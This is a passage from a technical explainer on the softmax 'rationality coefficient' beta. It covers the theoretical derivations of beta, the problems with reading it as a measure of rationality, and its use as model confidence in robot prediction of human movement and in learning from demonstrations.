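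Comparing several pairs is more informative, because it shows whether the odds multiply. In the probit model, the odds are about 2.6 for A against B and 25 for B against C. Their product is 64, but the model's odds for A against C are 106. Large mistakes are also much rarer in the probit model. When one option is worth 10 units less than the other, the person picks it about once in 22,000 choices under softmax and about once in 470 million under probit.

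A perfect logistic fit to every pair would not determine the choice probabilities in larger sets. In the drinks example, suppose there are only coffee and tea, and coffee is worth one unit more. Under softmax, the chance of choosing coffee is 73% whether there is one cup of each or ten. With normal errors, it rises from 72% with one cup of each to about 84% with ten, because the largest of ten normal errors varies less than a single error and so is less likely to put tea ahead of coffee.

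### Settling for "good enough"

Jeon, Milli and Dragan give a derivation based on Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. The derivation assumes that such a person's average result falls short of the best by some amount ε. Many probability distributions have this average, so Jeon and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy to choose the most spread-out one consistent with what the modeller knows, which keeps unsupported information out of the model.

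The problem is to maximise −Σ P(*a*) ln P(*a*) subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to one, and the average value equals the best value minus ε. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, β to the average value and μ to the sum, and sets the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

$$-\ln P(a)-1+\beta\,Q(a)+\mu=0$$

So ln P(*a*) is βQ(*a*) plus the same constant for every option. Exponentiating gives softmax, and the condition on the average then determines beta. A larger shortfall requires a lower beta.

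Beta is also a rate of exchange here. Dividing the derivative of the entropy by the derivative of the average value, both worked out earlier, gives

$$\frac{dH}{d\bar Q}=-\beta$$

If the walker tolerates an extra 0.01 units of shortfall, the greatest possible entropy rises by about 0.01β. When beta is high, a little extra tolerance would therefore allow much more varied behaviour.

Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent holds only for their version of satisficing, which constrains the average value of the choices. In Simon's version, each chosen option has to meet a threshold. A walker who takes the first route that comes to mind worth at least 9 would choose A and B equally often and never choose C. The average is 9.5, the same as for a softmax walker with a beta of 0.67, who takes the three routes 63%, 32% and 4% of the time. A modeller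 who knew about the threshold should include it as a constraint. The probabilities in this derivation describe what the modeller doesn't know, and the person could be following a completely predictable rule.

### A price on deliberation

Ortega and Braun attribute imperfect choice to the cost of thinking. They begin with the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities and make three assumptions about it. The cost depends only on the probability *p* of the possibilities that remain, it is higher when *p* is lower, and the costs of successive steps add up. Narrowing eight equally likely routes to one takes three halvings, so it must cost three times as much as narrowing two routes to one. Since the probabilities of successive steps multiply while their costs add, the cost has to be logarithmic:

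$$\text{cost}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln p$$

A decision changes the person's initial inclinations, $P_0$, into final choice probabilities, *P*. The person does best by maximising the average value minus the cost of this change:

$$\sum_a P(a)\,Q(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{P_0(a)}$$

The solution is the prior-weighted version of softmax described earlier, with the initial inclinations as the prior. The sum on the right measures information in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm, so one bit is about 0.69 nats. Beta therefore sets the trade-off between value and deliberation, with each nat counting as a loss of 1/β units of value.

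Suppose the walker starts with no inclination towards any route and has a beta of 1. Softmax improves the average by 1.35 units over random choice and requires 0.45 units of deliberation, for a net gain of 0.89. Always taking A, the best route, would improve the average by 1.67 but require 1.10 units of deliberation, for a net gain of 0.57, so the extra deliberation isn't worthwhile at this beta.

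One objection is that working out the best trade-off between value and effort is harder than finding the best route. Ortega and Braun reply that the person doesn't reason about the limits, but samples options at random until time or energy runs out, then takes the best one found. They argue that beta can stand for the number of samples. However, this sampling rule matches softmax only loosely. With three random samples, the walker takes A 70% of the time, B 26% and C 4%, which is close to softmax at a beta of 1. But these percentages depend only on how the options rank. They would be the same if B were a hundredth of a unit worse than A, whereas softmax would then choose A and B almost equally often. Ortega and Braun prove a bound on the difference between the two rules, but it is informative only for large numbers of samples, when both rules nearly always pick the best option.

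An earlier version of the theory derives utilities from choice probabilities. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, treat whatever a person is more likely to do as more desirable to them. With similar assumptions, they show that utility must equal the temperature times the logarithm of the probability, plus a constant. Any behaviour that gives every option some probability fits this formula for some set of utilities, so the formula rules out no such behaviour without independent evidence about what the person values.

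A model can also cap deliberation instead of penalizing it. In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016) assume that deliberation can change a person's initial inclinations by at most a fixed number of bits. The best choice probabilities have the same exponential form. The Lagrange multiplier on that limit then determines beta, so beta depends on the values at stake as well as on the person.

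Economists have a related account in which the person doesn't know what the options are worth and finding out takes effort. Matějka and McKay (2011), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, find that the best strategy produces softmax choices if the options look equivalent beforehand. Otherwise, the probabilities also depend on the person's prior beliefs. For example, a walker who expects route A to be fastest will tend to take it even on some days when roadworks make it slow, because checking every morning takes too much effort. The randomness comes from incomplete knowledge of the day's conditions, and beta rises as information becomes easier to get.

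All of these results measure information by Shannon's formula, which contains a logarithm. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show that, for a given set of prior beliefs, other ways of measuring the cost of information can reproduce any model in which people maximise value plus noise, including the probit model. Costly information therefore favours the exponential only if there is a separate reason to think that the cost follows Shannon's formula.

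### Chance and choice

Pitis begins with a conflict between softmax and expected utility theory. The theory's independence axiom, which is different from independence of irrelevant alternatives, implies that a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. At a beta of 1, a lottery that sent the walker down the three routes with the softmax probabilities would be worth 9.68. But the soft value of choosing among the routes is 10.33, because it includes an entropy bonus.

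His solution is to apply the expected-utility axioms only to chance, meaning events such as weather and traffic that the person doesn't control. Different axioms apply to choice:

- The odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values.
- The probability of choosing an option depends only on how much value the choice set would lose without it.
- Better options are more probable, and improving an option never makes the choice set worth less.

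Given at least three options and some technical conditions, these axioms hold only if the agent chooses by softmax and values each choice set at its soft value. The softmax rule follows from the argument about differences. For the soft value, Pitis shows that removing an option with probability *p* must lower the set's value by −ln(1 − *p*)/β.

The walker's routes illustrate why. Route C alone is worth 6. Adding B, which the walker would choose over C 95.3% of the time, raises the value by 3.05. Adding A, which the walker would choose from all three routes 72.1% of the time, raises it by another 1.28, to 10.33. Starting with A gives 10, then B adds 0.313 and C adds 0.013, so the total is again 10.33. The order in which the routes are added can't affect the value of the complete set, and only a logarithmic rule meets this requirement for all possible probabilities.

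Pitis calls the difference between 10.33 and 9.68 the *option premium*, the extra value of making a choice instead of having its outcome imposed. This premium is the H/β bonus in the soft value, so 1/β is the expected reward that the agent would give up for one more unit of entropy. An agent with a low beta therefore places a high value on keeping its options open.

Pitis acknowledges that the axiom about removing options is a strong assumption and that much of his result depends on it. It excludes ordinary averaging, for example. If several options are equally good, removing one leaves the average unchanged, but the probability of choosing that option depends on how many there are. A perfectly rational chooser fails a different axiom, which requires B to be more probable than C, because it gives both a probability of zero. Pitis also assumes that choosing is valuable in itself, without explaining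 why. His axioms are meant to guide the design of artificial agents, so accepting them gives no particular reason to expect people to choose this way.

No axiom determines beta. The theorem holds for any positive value, and Pitis argues that the same is true of the other axiomatic derivations.

### Shared mathematics, different sources of randomness

Pitis treats the agreement between so many derivations as evidence that the exponential form is important, but the derivations are less independent than their number suggests. The satisficing argument, the deliberation argument with equal initial inclinations, and Pitis's axioms all lead to the same optimisation problem, in which the person or the modeller maximises average value plus H/β. In each case a logarithm enters because one quantity adds while another multiplies, and the exponential is the inverse of the logarithm.

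Researchers agree much less about where the randomness comes from. Thurstone attributes it to the person's impressions, economists often attribute it to what the analyst can't see, and Ortega and Braun attribute it to the limits of deliberation. Jeon and colleagues use probabilities to represent the modeller's ignorance, while Luce's axiom is compatible with any of these sources. In Pitis's account, the agent itself produces the randomness and has a reason to value it.

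These differences affect what should happen to beta when the stakes change. Suppose the walker has a beta of 0.67 and takes A 63% of the time, and the values of all three routes then double.

| What stays the same | New beta | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the noise, or price of information | 0.67 | 79% |
| Tolerated shortfall of 0.5 units | 0.61 | 77% |
| Amount of deliberation | 0.33 | 63% |

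Suppose the stakes double. If the noise or the utility penalty per unit of information is fixed, beta stays the same and the walker chooses more accurately. If the walker can only deliberate a fixed amount, accuracy stays the same and beta halves. Predicting high-stakes choices from a beta estimated at low stakes therefore requires an assumption about what causes the randomness, and the softmax formula doesn't provide one.

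## Why is beta called a rationality coefficient, and what does the name get wrong?

It isn't clear who first called beta a rationality coefficient. The name is common in AI research, but the practice of interpreting beta as a degree of rationality probably comes largely from game theory, where perfect rationality was already the standard assumption.

### From precision to rationality

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) studies games in which every player chooses noisily and assumes that the others do the same. The expected payoff of a move depends on how likely the other players are to make each of theirs. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player's choice probabilities are a noisy response to the other players' probabilities. In the softmax version, as the errors shrink to zero, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could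 do better by changing strategy alone. Economists often call the coefficient *precision*, a fairly neutral word for how closely choices follow expected payoffs.

In *Information Theory* (2004), Wolpert connected the same choice rule to statistical physics and described it in terms of rationality. He applied the maximum-entropy argument to an observer who knows a player's average result and the other players' strategies. In the observer's estimate, beta sets the weight of the player's expected cost relative to the entropy of the player's choices. A perfectly rational player would minimise the cost, and a perfectly irrational one would maximise the entropy by choosing uniformly at random. Wolpert concluded that beta specifies the balance between the player's rational and irrational behaviour.

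That conclusion goes further than the derivation, in which the observer infers beta from the player's average result, whatever caused it. Random choice is also an odd standard for perfect irrationality, since a player with a negative beta does worse. Wolpert allows for such players but thinks they are rare.

Three years later, Ramachandran and Amir described their coefficient, alpha, as the "degree of confidence" that an observer has in an expert's ability to choose high-value actions. So one of the founding papers of Bayesian reward inference already treated the coefficient as a measure of the observer's confidence, although that confidence was in the expert's skill.

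Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, write that beta is "traditionally called" the rationality coefficient, and that people commonly take zero to mean an irrational person and infinity a perfectly rational one. They prefer to call it *model confidence*, meaning confidence in the robot's model of the person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call it the "rationality constant" and justify the name with the same two extremes.

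### The case for the name

Chan and colleagues give a sound but limited reason for the name. If the objective, units and choice set are held fixed, a higher beta means a better average result, both for a single choice and for a sequence of choices made using soft values. A higher beta also makes serious mistakes especially rare, and it seems reasonable to call someone more rational if they make mistakes only when little is at stake.

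When outcomes also depend on other people's choices, one choice is better than another only given what the others do. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. At a beta of zero, both players cooperate half the time and average 2.25 each. In the quantal response equilibrium at a beta of 1, they cooperate 23% of the time and average 1.63. As beta grows further, they approach the Nash equilibrium, where they always defect and get 1 each. A higher beta therefore leaves both players worse off, even though each responds more accurately to the other. Game theorists would still call these players more rational, because defecting gives a player more whatever the other does.

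The name "rationality coefficient" suits beta as a ranking of how rational choices are, but only under fairly strict conditions. Most problems with the name arise when people use it where those conditions don't hold or nobody has checked them.

### A bare number has no meaning

Suppose a modeller multiplies every value by a positive constant *k* and divides beta by the same constant. The new probability of action *a* is

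$$P'(a)=\frac{\exp\big(\tfrac{\beta}{k}\,kQ(a)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\tfrac{\beta}{k}\,kQ(b)\big)}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\,Q(b))}=P(a)$$

Multiplying every value by a constant and dividing beta by the same constant changes no prediction, because the constant cancels in every exponent. For example, a walker with a beta of 1 might save 10, 9 and 6 minutes on routes A, B and C. In seconds, the values are 600, 540 and 360, and beta is 1/60. The difference between A and B is 60 seconds, and 60 times 1/60 is 1, so the log-odds of choosing A over B are the same as before. In hours, beta would be 60.

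The exponent has to be a pure number, so beta's units are the inverse of the units used for value. A beta of 1 must therefore be given with its unit, such as "per minute". Someone who switched from minutes to seconds but left beta at 1 would predict odds of about 10²⁶ to 1 in favour of A over B, for a walker who actually takes B on more than a quarter of days.

Pitis concludes that any claim about the "right" temperature is meaningless until someone fixes the reward scale. Even technical work can miss this. Ramachandran and Amir prove that their sampling method runs quickly if rewards are small, and argue that this is hardly a restriction because multiplying all the estimated rewards by a constant afterwards doesn't change which policy is best. The best policy does stay the same, but with alpha held fixed, smaller rewards also make the predicted choices noisier, so the observer will have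 drawn weaker conclusions from the expert's behaviour before the rewards are rescaled.

Comparing people raises the same problem. Suppose one route is a minute faster than another, and Ana chooses it with odds of 7.4 to 1 and Ben with odds of 2.7 to 1. If we define value in minutes, Ana's beta is 2 and Ben's is 1. If values are supposed to measure how much each person cares, an equally good explanation is that Ana and Ben are equally precise and a minute matters twice as much to her. We can't tell from their route choices which explanation is right. A person who doesn't much mind being late may therefore look less rational than one who does.

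*Impact of Attitude and Bounded Rationality on Collective Behavioral Transitions* (Song, Cvetkovic and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the scale matters in practice. Each person in its simulation either performs some behaviour, which has a value between 0 and 1 called the intention, or rejects it, which has a value of 1 minus the intention. Song and colleagues interpret beta as rationality, while noting that the terminology varies. They treat a beta of 10 as standard for ordinary people and describe agents with a beta of 50 as fully rational. They chose 10 partly because some of them had earlier inferred an average of about 8.3 from a survey of Swedish students about unlikely events.

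These labels depend on measuring intentions from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 100, the ordinary person would have a beta of 0.1 and the fully rational one a beta of 0.5. Using a beta from a survey in a simulation also makes sense only if a unit of value means the same in both. Even at a beta of 50, an agent with an intention of 0.51 rejects the behaviour 27% of the time, because the two options differ in value by only 0.02.

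### Another aim, or a false belief

Even with the units fixed, the fitted beta depends on whose objective the values describe. The best-fitting beta is the one at which the average value predicted by the model matches the average value of the person's actual choices. Suppose a walker loves scenery and takes route C every day because it is the prettiest. An observer who assumes that the walker wants to save time records an average of 6 minutes saved, which is worse than the 8.33 minutes that random choice would give. If beta can't be negative, the best fit is zero, so the observer's model describes someone who picks routes at random, even though the walker always takes the route they like best.

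A false belief can have a similar effect even when the observer has the right objective. Imagine a walker who does want to save time but wrongly believes that roadworks have closed route A. This walker takes B every day and saves 9 minutes. Setting the model's average to 9 gives

$$e^{\beta}\times 1+1\times 0+e^{-3\beta}\times(-3)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta=\frac{\ln 3}{4}\approx 0.27$$

where each term is a route's weight relative to B's, multiplied by how far the route's value lies from 9. At this beta, the model predicts that the walker takes A on 48% of days, B on 36% and C on 16%. Taking A out of the choice set, as the walker has done mentally, leaves B as the best option. The walker then chooses perfectly, and the best-fitting beta is infinite.

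Neuroscientists face this problem when they judge an animal's behaviour by the rules of an experiment that the animal may have misunderstood. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) starts from the hypothesis that animals choose the best action according to their own internal model of the world, even when an outside observer would call the action suboptimal. Its method tries to infer that model from the behaviour. The animal can then count as rational, but largely because the method assumes that it is. A modeller with enough freedom to choose the animal's beliefs could make almost any behaviour look sensible.

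Chan and colleagues also keep beliefs separate from beta, which in their model governs only how noisily a person chooses among actions. Other parameters represent different departures from optimal planning, such as shortsightedness and mistaken beliefs about chance. For example, they model the illusion of control by raising each outcome's true probability to a power *n* and rescaling. When *n* is above 1, likely outcomes seem more certain than they are.

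For example, suppose a ferry runs 60% of the time, and the ferry route saves the walker 12 minutes when it runs and 4 when it doesn't. The ferry route saves 8.8 minutes on average, so route A, which reliably saves 10, is better. A walker with *n* equal to 3 thinks the ferry runs 77% of the time and expects the ferry route to save 10.2 minutes. If they always choose the route they expect to save more time, they take the ferry route every day and lose an average of 1.2 minutes a trip. Their beta is infinite when measured against their own beliefs, but the best-fitting beta is zero when measured against the ferry's true reliability.

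One can defend the outside observer's standard. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) measure an agent's rationality by its *value loss*, the difference in true value between the best action and the one it took. They acknowledge that an agent can act suboptimally while being rational by its own beliefs, but they argue that what a trained AI system has learned is mostly hidden, and that its behaviour is what affects other people. The same could be said of the walker, since someone waiting at the other end cares how late the walker is, whatever the walker's reasons.

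If this is the aim, value loss has an advantage over beta because it requires no assumption about how mistakes are distributed. The walker who believes in the roadworks loses exactly one minute a day, whereas a beta of 0.27 implies false predictions about routes A and C. But value loss measures performance. If "rational" means acting sensibly on one's beliefs, neither value loss nor beta measures it without independent evidence of what the person believed.

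### Randomness that helps people learn

So far the walker has known, or believed they knew, what each route was worth. When people are still learning what their options are worth, choosing the one that currently looks best can be a mistake. Suppose a familiar route saves 9 minutes and a new one saves either 12 or 4, with equal probability. The new route saves 8 minutes on average, so a person making only one trip should take the familiar one. Over six trips, the familiar route saves 54 minutes in total. Trying the new route first saves 72 minutes if it turns out well and 49 if the person has to switch back, an average of 60.5.

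A walker who tosses a coin to choose the first route, then uses what they learn on later trips, saves 57.25 minutes on average over six trips. This is more than someone who always takes the route with the higher expected saving. If there is only one trip, the coin toss saves half a minute less on average than taking that route. Whether the random choice helps here depends on how many trips are left.

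Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) tested whether people adjust their behaviour in this way in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*. In their *horizon task*, a person plays a series of games with two slot machines whose average payouts stay fixed within a game. Each machine's payouts vary around its average with a standard deviation of 8 points (*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*), so a few plays give only a rough idea of which machine is better.

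The experimenter dictates the first four plays of each game, and the person then has either one free choice or six. The comparison uses just the first free choice, when the two kinds of game differ only in how many choices remain. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that a person with one choice left can't benefit from anything they learn from it, so the shorter games provide a baseline for how variable that person's choices are when they have no reason to explore.

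Wilson and colleagues found that people chose more variably in the longer games, and concluded that people can control this variability and use it to explore. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, repeated the finding with 65 people who played an average of more than 150 games each. When people had seen each machine twice, they were more likely to pick the one that had averaged less if they had six choices left than if they had one. The increase was eight times its standard error (t(64) = 7.99), which chance alone would very rarely produce.

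Wang and Wilson model the first free choice by adding random noise to the difference in value between the machines. The noise follows a logistic distribution, which makes the choice rule softmax for two options, with

$$\beta=\frac{\pi}{\sqrt3\,\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in points. Noise of 8 points corresponds to a beta of 0.23 per point and noise of 16 points to half that. The fitted noise was higher in the longer games, so beta was lower. Read literally, the name "rationality coefficient" would mean that the same people became less rational whenever they had more to gain from learning.

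A defender of the name could reply that the model has the wrong action values. If learning is useful, a choice's value should include what the person learns from it, and exploring might then be the best action. This reply explains deliberate exploration well. In other games, people had seen one machine once and the other three times, and they picked the less familiar machine more often when six choices remained. Wang and Wilson account for that with a separate bonus for information. But when people have seen both machines equally often, this bonus favours neither, and the extra variability remains.

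An ideal planner would not use the coin toss in the example above, because trying the new route on purpose saves more. But Wang and Wilson point out that finding the best plan is computationally intractable in most problems of this kind, while random exploration is simple and can come close to the best result. So a person who lacks the time or ability to plan perfectly may do well to choose at random sometimes, and a lower beta can be part of a good strategy. The experiments don't quite prove that this is why people choose at random, because people might also take less care over the first of six choices than over one that decides the whole game.

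Some of the variability isn't random. Wang and Wilson showed participants each game twice, several minutes apart, with identical payouts in the first four plays, and didn't tell them about the repeats. If people's choices depended only on what they had seen, they would choose the same machine both times. If the noise were purely random, a person who picks the lower-paying machine with probability *p* would choose differently the second time with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 42% when *p* is 30%. The results fell between these two predictions. Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the variability was a predictable response to the payouts that their model of values had missed, and that up to 86% was random or depended on something other than the payouts. Both parts grew in proportion when people had more choices left.

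Simulations by Song and colleagues suggest that noise may help groups too. Their 300 simulated people imitate one another and learn from their own experience, and about 10% of them perform a beneficial behaviour at the start. When people give their own attitudes a weight of 70%, everyone adopts the behaviour within about 48 steps at a beta of 5 and about 300 steps at a beta of 10. At a beta of 50 it never catches on. A little randomness produces early adopters, who discover the benefit and influence the rest. Too much randomness prevents any consensus, and at a beta of 0.1 the share of adopters hovers around half. Because these results come from a model that assumes the behaviour is beneficial, they show only that such an effect is possible.

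Ramachandran and Amir exclude cases like these by assuming that the expert is maximising reward rather than exploring, and that the expert's way of choosing doesn't change with experience. An expert taxi driver might roughly satisfy both conditions, but someone new to a city wouldn't.

### Mistakes in learning that look like mistakes in choosing

In the softmax model, a person's values are exact and errors enter only when they choose. But a person who always picks the option they currently think best can produce much the same data if their estimates of those values are unreliable.

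Suppose routes A and B save 10 and 9 minutes every day, and a walker hears each evening how long both took. The walker moves each estimate 30% of the way towards the latest figure, but does the sum imprecisely:

$$\hat Q_{t+1}=\hat Q_t+0.3\,(r_t-\hat Q_t)+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the day's saving and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random slip, drawn separately for each route from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 minutes. The effect of each slip shrinks by 30% a day while new slips are added, so the error in the *difference* between the two estimates settles at a standard deviation of about 1.6 minutes. The walker always takes the route with the higher estimate, which is B 26% of the time. An observer who knows only the true values and how often the walker takes each route would fit a beta of about 1.

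The two models differ in the order of their choices. A softmax walker with this beta takes B on 26% of days, regardless of what happened the day before. In the learning model, the error that put B ahead one day mostly persists to the next, so after a day on B, the chance of taking it again is 61%.

Neuroscientists have fitted models with this kind of noise to people's choices in reward-learning experiments. They concluded that imprecise learning explains most of the choices in which people passed over the option that should have looked best to them. Researchers had previously put such choices down to exploration. Brain activity in response to rewards, and brief widening of the pupils, predicted how much the learning steps varied from trial to trial.

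That result counts against reading the horizon task as evidence that people's randomness is mostly purposeful. Both findings can be right, since the tasks differ and people may have more than one source of noise. Imprecise learning alone wouldn't explain why people choose more variably when more choices remain, unless they also learn less carefully in longer games.

*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* uses separate parameters for noise in learning and the temperature of choice. In one of the experiment's three conditions, people chose more variably than in the other two but learned more precisely. A model with beta as its only source of noise would have combined these opposite changes in one number, and would have shown no change if they had cancelled out.

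The paper also uses simulated learners to estimate how much each kind of noise reduces reward. It removes one source at a time while keeping the other, and measures the loss on a scale where 0% means that the noise doesn't reduce reward and 100% means that the learner does no better than chance. Separate estimates are useful because the two kinds of noise have different remedies. Better records of past journey times would help a walker whose estimates drift, but not one who knows which route is best and absent-mindedly takes another.

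### Consistency with a stated objective

Beta describes how consistently a person's choices follow a particular objective, measured in particular units, within a particular choice set, which is different from how consistently the person behaves. The walker who believes in the roadworks takes route B every day, and a test like Wang and Wilson's repeated games would show no inconsistency. Yet the walker's beta for saving time is 0.27 per minute, and a softmax walker with that beta would take different routes on two given days 61% of the time.

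If a modeller reports "a beta of 0.27 per minute saved, for routes A, B and C at their true journey times", other people can check that description and, in this case, find that it is poor. Reporting 1/β may be even clearer, because it is in the same units as the values. For this walker, 1/β is 3.6 minutes, the time saving at which the model predicts odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the faster route.

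## Can a low beta mean that the model is wrong rather than the person?

The walker who loves scenery got a beta of zero only because the observer had the wrong objective. Fisac and colleagues make practical use of such mismatches for a robot that shares a room with a pedestrian and has to predict where the person will walk. The robot's model will sometimes leave out a goal or an obstacle. If the robot keeps re-estimating beta, the estimate should fall when the person's actions don't fit the model. The robot can then make its predictions less certain and keep further away, even if it doesn't find out what is missing from the model.

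Beta, here called *model confidence*, is then a continually updated measure of how well the model is working, rather than a fixed trait of the person.

### Estimating beta while the person moves

The robot gives a probability to each of about ten values of beta, spaced on a logarithmic scale. These probabilities are its *belief*, written b(β). After each step *a* that the person takes, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, with values of beta in place of candidate objectives:

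$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta)=\frac{P(a\mid\beta)\,b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(a\mid\beta')\,b(\beta')}$$

Suppose an observer watches the walker choose among the three routes and considers only two values of beta, 0 and 3, which the observer initially treats as equally likely.

| Route taken | Chance if beta is 0 | Chance if beta is 3 | New belief in a beta of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 95.3% | 74% |
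| B | 33.3% | 4.7% | 12% |
| C | 33.3% | 0.0006% | 0.002% |

One trip by route C practically rules out a beta of 3, while one trip by route A raises the probability of that beta only to 74%. A person choosing at random takes A a third of the time, so no beta can make A more than three times as likely as it is under random choice, but a high enough beta can make a bad choice arbitrarily unlikely.

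This asymmetry mostly suits a robot near a person, because the robot becomes cautious faster than it becomes confident. But its confidence can return too slowly. After one trip by C, the walker would have to take A eleven times in a row before a beta of 3 became the more likely candidate again. Fisac and colleagues deal with this by moving the belief part of the way towards equal probabilities between one observation and the next, so that old evidence gradually counts for less. If the belief moves 10% of the way each time, three trips by A are enough.

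To predict the next step, the robot averages the predictions for all the betas, weighted by how probable it considers each beta. After one trip by route A, it predicts A with a probability of 79%, B with 12% and C with 9%. No single beta gives these probabilities, since a beta that put A at 79% would put C at only 0.35%. Averaging therefore gives the worst route, C, a much higher probability, while the best route remains the most likely.

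If the robot is also unsure of the person's goal, it keeps a probability for every pair of goal and beta. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) gives each person in the room a separate beta. The amount of computation limited this approach for some time, because the robot has to work through every combination of goal, beta and action at every future step. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, instead simulate many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. Each simulation draws a goal and a beta for the person from the robot's current belief and moves the person accordingly. They report predictions 125 times a second, about 300 times as fast as equivalent methods on an ordinary processor, and demonstrate the method on a real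 robot moving among several people.

### A quadcopter and a pedestrian

Fisac and colleagues tested their method on a small quadcopter crossing a room where someone is walking. In the drone's model, the person wants to reach a known goal by the shortest path, so the value of a step is minus the total distance the person would then walk. The drone flies at no more than 0.25 metres per second in each direction, while the person moves at about 1 metre per second. It is too slow to dodge at the last moment, so it depends on good predictions. Its planner accepts a path only if the estimated chance of a collision is at most 1%.

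A simulated drone observed 48 recorded walks by 16 people. In one setting, the person walked straight to the known goal. In another, the person had to go round a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model. In the last, the person visited two known goals and then returned to the start, which wasn't on the drone's list of goals.

They compared inferred beta with two fixed values, 0.05 and 10, which imply very different behaviour. A walk that starts with a one-metre step directly away from the goal is two metres longer than one that starts with a one-metre step towards it. The step towards the goal is therefore only 1.1 times as likely as the step away at a beta of 0.05, but about 485 million times as likely at a beta of 10.

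When the model was complete, all three drones flew about equally safely and efficiently. With the spill, the drone that inferred beta almost always kept a safe distance from the person, while the other two came closer. It also reached its own goal sooner. With the unknown goal, the three drones kept similar distances, but the one that inferred beta finished several seconds sooner.

The drone with a beta of 0.05 came closer to the person at the spill, which is surprising because it was supposed to be the cautious one. Fisac and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps its wide detours kept it in the person's way longer.

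The results support inferring beta over fixing it at either extreme. The experiment didn't include a sensible fixed value in between, so it doesn't show that inferring beta is better than using one. The recorded people also couldn't react to the drone, and a pedestrian who swerved to avoid it would be harder to predict.

### Learning from demonstrations and corrections

A robot that is learning what someone wants has another reason to estimate beta. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the objectives on the robot's list, so one of them can get most of it even if none is right. If a movement has a probability of one in a billion under one objective and one in a million under another, the second gets 99.9% of the probability.

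Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) address this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by inferring the objective and beta together. If every objective fits best with a low beta, the robot can stop and ask for clarification or ignore what the person did. Ignoring it follows from the formula, because at a beta of zero all objectives make the same predictions, so an observation doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the objective.

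Their robot arm carried a cup from a shelf to a table. Each objective was a set of weights on three features of the movement: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. To make betas comparable, they fixed the overall size of the weights, which left 19 possible objectives to combine with nine betas from 0.01 to 100.

Twelve people guided the robot's arm by hand in two tasks, and both results were what the method should produce. When they tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high beta for the right objective. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, a distance not among the robot's features, the robot's belief spread over all the objectives at the lowest betas.

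The robot's inferences were less reliable in two other cases. From a different starting position, some of the people protecting their clothes also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup near the table, a single demonstration often left the objective unclear. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole movement, so the ideal was to lower the cup to the table immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. The robot found the right objective when it used all twelve demonstrations together.

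Corrections call for a faster method, because the person pushes the arm while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues compare the push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here *u* is the actual push, *u*\* is the smallest sufficient one, *k* is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the cost of effort. Pushing the arm straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so it gives a high beta. If someone twists the arm to set the cup upright and the robot's model doesn't include tilt, most of the effort looks wasted and beta is low.

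In a test with twelve more people, corrections to features in the robot's model gave significantly higher betas than corrections to other features (p = 0.0017). The robot then used these results to estimate how likely each later correction was to concern a feature in its model, and learned less from a correction when that was unlikely.

A final group of twelve people tried this method and an ordinary one that learned fully from every correction. Each person first saw the movement they were supposed to teach. When the robot's model included the relevant feature, the two methods did equally well. When it didn't, the new method came significantly closer to the right behaviour (p = 0.001). People also reported undoing fewer unwanted changes, though they didn't rate the robot as better at understanding or completing the task. Those ratings seem fair, since a robot that ignores a correction avoids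 learning something false but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to choose a value for beta instead of inferring it along with the objective. The paper's own method doesn't infer beta either, and the paper leaves that to future work.

### Sharing control of an arm

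In shared control, a person steers a robot while the robot guesses the goal and helps. A wrong guess is especially annoying here because the robot pulls against the person. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, use beta to decide how much to help. For each known task, they estimate

$$\hat\beta=\frac{t\,k}{2\times\text{excess cost}}$$

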